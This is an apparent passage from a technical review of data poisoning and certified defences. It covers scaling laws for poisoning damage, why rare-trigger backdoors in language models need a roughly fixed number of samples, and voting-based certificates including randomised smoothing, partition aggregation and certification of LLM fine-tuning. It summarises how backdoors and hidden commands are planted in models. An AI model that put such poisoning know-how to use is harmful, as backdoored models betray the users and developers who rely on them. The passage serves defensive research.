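A higher cutoff τ reduces the error from shortened messages but increases the error the injected samples can cause. The two errors are equal when τ = ε^(−1/q). Each is then ε^(1−1/q), and squaring this gives damage proportional to ε^(2−2/q). The exponent is 1 for q = 2 and approaches 2 as q grows and extreme values become rarer.

The exact version of the model resembles a large collection of separate averages, and the exponent depends on how many genuine samples each average has. If each has many, the poisoned samples spread over all the averages and move each one slightly, which gives the exponent above. If each has only a few, a single poisoned sample can badly distort the average it affects, while most of the others are unaffected. The exponent is then q/(q + 2), or 0.5 for q = 2. Reducing the share of poisoned samples from 1% to 0.01% would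 cut the damage a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. Simulations agreed with both exponents.

The link to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues propose that stopping training after a limited time works like a cutoff, because it leaves the slowest-learning parts of the model unfinished. They support the idea with measurements on one model with 168 million parameters, but describe it as a modelling hypothesis. Their comparison between model sizes is also harder to interpret, because the listed training budget for the largest model is about twice what their formula gives and the exponent depends on training time.

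### Why a rare trigger is a special case

The difference between backdoors and general damage makes sense if the attacker has to compete only with clean data that bear on the planted behaviour. Suppose a training set has n clean samples and a share r of them teach the opposite of what the attacker wants. To match them, the attacker needs about

n × r

false samples. In the example with the new product, n was 1,000 and r was 10%, so the attacker needed 100. Doubling the clean data would have doubled that number, which is why the theorem by Kearns and Li uses a fraction.

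If the attacker invents a trigger phrase that appears nowhere in the clean data, r is zero, and adding more clean text does not contradict the poison. The attacker still needs enough samples for the model to learn the connection, but there is no obvious reason for this number to grow with n. The opposite is true of an attack on general language quality, because almost every clean document helps to maintain that quality.

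Many attacks fall between these two. A campaign to change a model's opinion of Boeing competes with everything else in the training data about Boeing. The attacks on poem writing in *PoisonForge* had an advantage because the clean examples contained none of the targeted tasks. Ten poisoned poems might have much less effect if the training data also included a thousand ordinary ones.

This explanation is only a simple model, and clean data can matter even when they don't contradict the poison. Further clean training weakened the language-switching backdoor, and clean examples taught the agents in *SilentCall* when not to issue the hidden command. Still, the explanation suggests how to draw a security evaluation curve for poisoning. The number of injected samples belongs on the horizontal axis for a rare trigger, but their fraction of the training data is more informative for overall quality.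 For an attack on a familiar subject, the tester also needs to know how much clean data covers that subject.

### Claims beyond the tested sizes

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to plant documents while the number they need stays nearly the same. Their pretraining experiments support a near-constant number for models of up to 13 billion parameters and training sets of up to 260 billion tokens. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 250 of their documents would make up about 0.000003%. The result might hold at that size, but these experiments can't establish that. Anthropic writes in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more harmful behaviours.

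Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because vulnerability rose steadily across three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The threshold of 750 examples comes from one model size, one hidden command and one kind of trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues don't estimate the chance of success for any particular combination of clean and poisoned examples, because four runs are too few.

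The power law for overall quality is uncertain when the poisoned share is very small. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than most backdoor studies, and their theory predicts a different exponent for very small ones. Extending their curve down to 250 documents in a large training set could therefore give the wrong answer, even if the curve fits every model they trained.

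## Can a limit on the attacker be turned into a guarantee?

An experiment can test only the attacks that somebody has thought of, whereas a certificate covers every attack within a stated budget. For a test input x, it states that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r

where f is the classifier and r is the *certified radius*. For training data, it states that the classifier would give x the same label after any r insertions or deletions of training samples.

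The guarantee requires some limit on the attacker, because a spammer with no limit can send a legitimate email. This can be a limit on the kind of change instead of a numerical limit. For example, the guarantee for detectors with no negative weights covers only additions.

*Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. The remaining inputs aren't necessarily vulnerable, because most methods sometimes fail to find a proof when the prediction is safe.

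One way to certify a neural network is to track the range of possible values through every layer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, explain that such methods need special training and use more time and memory as the network grows. Voting methods avoid these problems because they don't depend on what happens inside the network.

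### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* turns an ordinary classifier into one with a certificate:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every feature of each copy.
2. Classify each copy with the ordinary classifier.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority answer stays the same for every change smaller than the ℓ2 radius

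R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because an attacker who moves the input also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. The votes fall fastest if the ordinary classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. With two classes, the leader's share after a move δ is then

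Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the example, a move of 0.4 lowers the leader's share from 90% to about 68%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. No classifier with the same initial votes can lose more. Since the worst case could be the true one, nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes alone.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change a hundred colour values by 0.064 each, or about 16 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A CIFAR-10 thumbnail has 3,072 colour values, so covering every change within the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would take a radius of about 1.74.

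The tester has to estimate pA from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. With only 100 copies, all given the same label, the tester can be confident only that pA is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to 0.75 for σ = 0.5. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the limit rises to about 1.9.

### What a larger radius costs

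More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the best noise level for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Classifying it without certification, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds, so an operator could reserve certification for testing. By 2023, the best certified accuracy at a radius of about 0.5 had risen to 71%.

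*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by using a linear approximation of the network around the input to calculate the effect of the noise. On CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method using the same type of noise. Within that radius, an attacker could change three colour values from zero to full brightness. However, a certificate calculated this way depends on the quality of the approximation as well as on the votes.

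Measured robustness is often higher than certified accuracy. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the detector withstood attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to cautious estimates from only 200 noisy copies. The attacks may also have been too weak, because the researchers designed them against a different model.

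### Deleting bytes from a program

Gaussian noise doesn't suit program files, since a byte can't become 0.3 larger. An ℓp distance also can't handle files of different lengths, and inserting one byte shifts every later byte. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another.

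The detector makes many copies of a file, deleting each byte with probability p, then uses a neural network to classify each copy and takes a majority vote. Suppose p is 99.5% and an attacker substitutes 128 bytes. The deletions remove all 128 with probability 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%. When they do, the remaining bytes are the same as if the attacker had done nothing. So if every copy of the original file was labeled "malicious", at least that share of the changed file's copies must be too, and the majority label stays the same.

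The same reasoning covers insertions and deletions. If a share μ of the copies votes for the winning label, the certified edit distance is

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

For p = 0.995, a unanimous vote certifies 138 bytes and a 90% vote certifies 101.

On public Windows programs, the detector classified 91% of files correctly with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. Without an attack, its accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network. It did worse on files from VirusTotal, where deleting 99% of bytes gave a median certified radius of only 68 bytes and lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

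Certification was slow because each file needed thousands of shortened copies. At a deletion rate of 95%, certifying the nearly 14,000 public test files took 65 hours of computing, or about 17 seconds per file. Training took 39 hours instead of 22. The researchers had not optimised the program for speed.

The certificate covers every file within the edit distance, including files that would crash. This makes the detector's task harder than necessary, but nobody has to define which changes preserve the malware's function. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) instead removes and adds noise to groups of features to protect against malware that rewrites its own code.

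### One vote for each part of the training data

Voting can also limit the effect of poisoned training samples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote on every test input.

A hash function assigns each sample to a part using only the sample's own contents. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. An inserted sample therefore enters one part and leaves the others unchanged, whereas if samples were assigned to parts in rotation, it would shift all the later samples into different parts. Levine and Feizi also sort each part and fix the random seed so that training is repeatable. The models trained on the unchanged parts are then exactly the same as before, so at most one vote can change.

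Suppose 250 models vote, with 150 for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other labels. An injected sample can at worst turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the lead of 90 by two. After 45 insertions, the two labels could be tied at 105 votes each. The prediction is therefore certified against 45 insertions if ties go to "cat", or 44 if they go to "dog". Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part of the training data.

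The table shows how many insertions or deletions the classifier could provably withstand while still labelling half of the test images correctly. The training times are totals on a single graphics card.

| Images | Parts | Certified changes | Accuracy without an attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 13.5 hours |
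| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 2.4 hours |

Even a unanimous vote of k models can certify at most k/2 changes, so a large certificate requires splitting the training data into many parts, but this leaves each model with less data. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model had about 200 training images and labelled only 35% of test images correctly. The models disagreed so often that the certificates became smaller.

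If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images, as long as it uses labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and had an accuracy of 89.0% without an attack.

The method also covers backdoors. For any fixed input, including one that contains the trigger, the poisoned models must give the same answer as clean models would. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this only works if the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

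*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked objects, assigning each link to a part using only the features of the two objects it joins. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information about the models themselves instead of assuming, as the plain vote count does, that a single bad sample can always flip a model's vote. Such improvements may be limited, because if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

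### A bound on the damage after removing outliers

Partition aggregation protects individual predictions. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead limit how much poisoning can raise a classifier's average loss, a measure of how badly it does on test data. Their learner first removes outliers and then trains on what is left. The attacker adds εn samples to n clean ones, and F is the set of possible samples that would pass the outlier filter. Then, approximately,

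test loss ≤ (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any sample in F)

for any choice of model parameters θ. The learner picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so that total can't exceed the total for any other θ. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean part alone can't exceed the total either. To get the strongest bound, Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that makes the right-hand side smallest.

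For example, suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data, and its largest loss on any sample that passes the filter is 0.5. If ε is 10%, the bound is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1. With a looser filter that lets through samples with losses as high as 5, the bound rises to 0.55.

The bound assumes that the training data represent the test data well and that the filter removes few important clean samples. The loss must also be convex, which rules out neural networks. With a non-convex loss, an attacker could steer training towards a solution worse than the true minimum.

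For an SVM that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 7% even when ε was 30%. For one that distinguished dogs from fish, it guaranteed at most 10%. The strongest attack the researchers tried caused an error of 4%. Film reviews were much harder to protect, and adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gave an attacker many ways to create harmful samples that didn't look like outliers.

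These results assume a filter that knows the true centre of each class. A real filter must estimate the centres from data that may be poisoned. When the attack could shift those estimates, 30% poisoned data raised the error on the digits to 40%. With 5% or less, the digits were still safe. The calculation also needs the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

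Outlier removal can also fail when the poisoned images look ordinary. In a CIFAR-10 test from *Witches' Brew* (2020), a filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned. Random removal would be expected to catch 200.

### Certified detection of poisoned samples

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) certify the detection of individual poisoned images. They train a preliminary model on the suspect data, add random noise to each image and measure how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A backdoor trigger strongly pushes the model towards one class, so predictions for poisoned images tend to change less. The detector flags images whose predictions are unusually stable compared with those for a small set of known clean images.

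Their theorem guarantees detection only if the trigger is *larger* than a certain ℓ2 size, because a weak trigger doesn't stabilise the predictions enough. For triggers of size 0.8 or more on CIFAR-10, the method detected 90.4% to 99.9% of poisoned images. When the attacker used smaller triggers and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate, the detection rate ranged from 99.7% when all classes were the same size to 46.5% when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest.

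A second theorem limits false alarms to α + 1/(n + 1), where α is a chosen error rate and n is the number of clean images. With α = 5% and n = 100, the limit is about 6%. But the measured rates reached 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on another collection, so the theorem's assumptions can't have held in those tests. One possible cause is that the model had trained on the suspect images but not on the clean comparison set, which would make its predictions more stable for all the suspect images, poisoned or not. The method may still be a useful detector, but an operator couldn't rely on the 6% limit.

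### Do the certified budgets cover known attacks?

Most attack experiments used undefended models, so they don't measure how many samples it would take to defeat a voting defence. Their sample counts can still be used to check whether a certificate would cover an attack of the same size.

| Defence | Certified budget | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of bytes | 128 bytes, for 91% of files | About 300 KB or more of added content in Demetrio and colleagues' tests |
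| Partition aggregation, CIFAR-10 | 9 images, for half of the test images | 16 images on average in Suciu and colleagues' image attack |
| Partition aggregation, digits | 448 images, for half of the test images | No comparable attack among those described above |

For programs, the 128-byte certificate covers less than a thousandth of the content that Demetrio and colleagues added. It does exceed the median size of two published attacks that edit only file headers, and Huang and colleagues found that 83% of matches with one set of industry detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Random deletion may still help beyond the certified distance. Huang and colleagues tested six attacks with no limit on edits, four of which far exceeded the certified distance. Their detector lowered the success rate of one of the strongest by 20 percentage points compared with the undefended network.

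The budgets are much closer for poisoned images, although nine images still fall short of sixteen. A defender can also limit how many samples each source supplies.

### Can large language models afford it?

The largest certificates for language models so far concern fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, trained an agent to choose among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter language model on each. This took less than two hours on one graphics card, because each copy was trained on only 100 examples and the method adjusted a small number of added parameters.

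For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different valid tool. The maximum is 250, so the models must have been nearly unanimous. In *PoisonForge*, just ten examples could plant a name or place, but that study's training set had only about 1,000 examples, which would give each model two if split among 500 models.

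Running the models takes the most resources. A single model answered in 0.3 seconds, while all 500 took 150 seconds when run one after another on the same card. Running them in parallel would cut the delay to 0.3 seconds but need much more hardware. Adjusting only the last three layers, so that the copies could share the rest of the computation, made the system about six times faster. But it also lowered the median certificate to 163 examples and the share of correct tool choices from 67% to 54%.

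Longer answers are harder to certify, because changing one word affects everything the model writes afterwards. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models on people's preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts. With ordinary voting, the guarantee for the best of the three models covered, on average, the first six tokens of an answer if one training example was changed, but only half a token if nine were changed.

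An attacker needs more poisoned data to make a model produce a particular harmful word than to change its output at all. In the earlier vote of 150 to 60, an attacker needs 46 changes to make the runner-up win, but 73 to make a label with only 5 votes win. Ghitu and Wicker use this difference to certify that a model won't produce a specified harmful text. With nine changed examples, they could still rule out the first token of that text for 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. Their headline figure of more than 90% comes from certifying 100 prompts together, which makes the attacker divide the allowed changes among them, something an attacker targeting a single prompt doesn't have to do.

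All these certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. The copies share the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could influence every vote. To guarantee protection against the 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, a developer would need about 500 models with no shared pretraining data. If the 260 billion tokens used for their largest model were split this way, each model would get about 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the original. Splitting the data needn't increase the total training compute, but it would give up most of the benefit of training a large model.

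### A certified answer can still be wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct, and a classifier that always gives the same answer would get one for every input. Ghitu and Wicker's agent chose the wrong tool for a third of requests, and a unanimous choice gets an equally large certificate whether it is right or wrong.

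A certificate also can't show whether someone has tampered with an input. If an attacker moves an image beyond the certified radius, the image may land deep inside the wrong class, where the classifier will certify the wrong answer. Slight rotations usually fall outside an ℓp certificate too. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to see which changes are not worth trying, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also worry that operators who hear the word "guaranteed" will neglect other protections.

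A certificate is still useful for an input of unknown origin, although the criticism is right about what it leaves out. If the classifier certifies the received image at radius r, and the attacker moved it by no more than r, then the original image is also within that radius and would have got the same label. The attack therefore didn't change the label, though the label may still be wrong. Similarly, if a prediction is certified against r injected training samples and the attacker injected no more than r, the clean data would have produced the same prediction.

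Both conclusions depend on the attacker staying within r, and the certificate makes that assumption explicit. A defence that has only survived a series of attacks also depends on assumptions, but they are harder to identify. With a certificate, an operator can compare r with what attackers do, and sometimes enforce that limit. For example, a company that accepts at most 100 fine-tuning examples from each contributor knows that two dishonest contributors can insert no more than 200. Those two contributors can't change any answer certified against 200 insertions, whatever they write.
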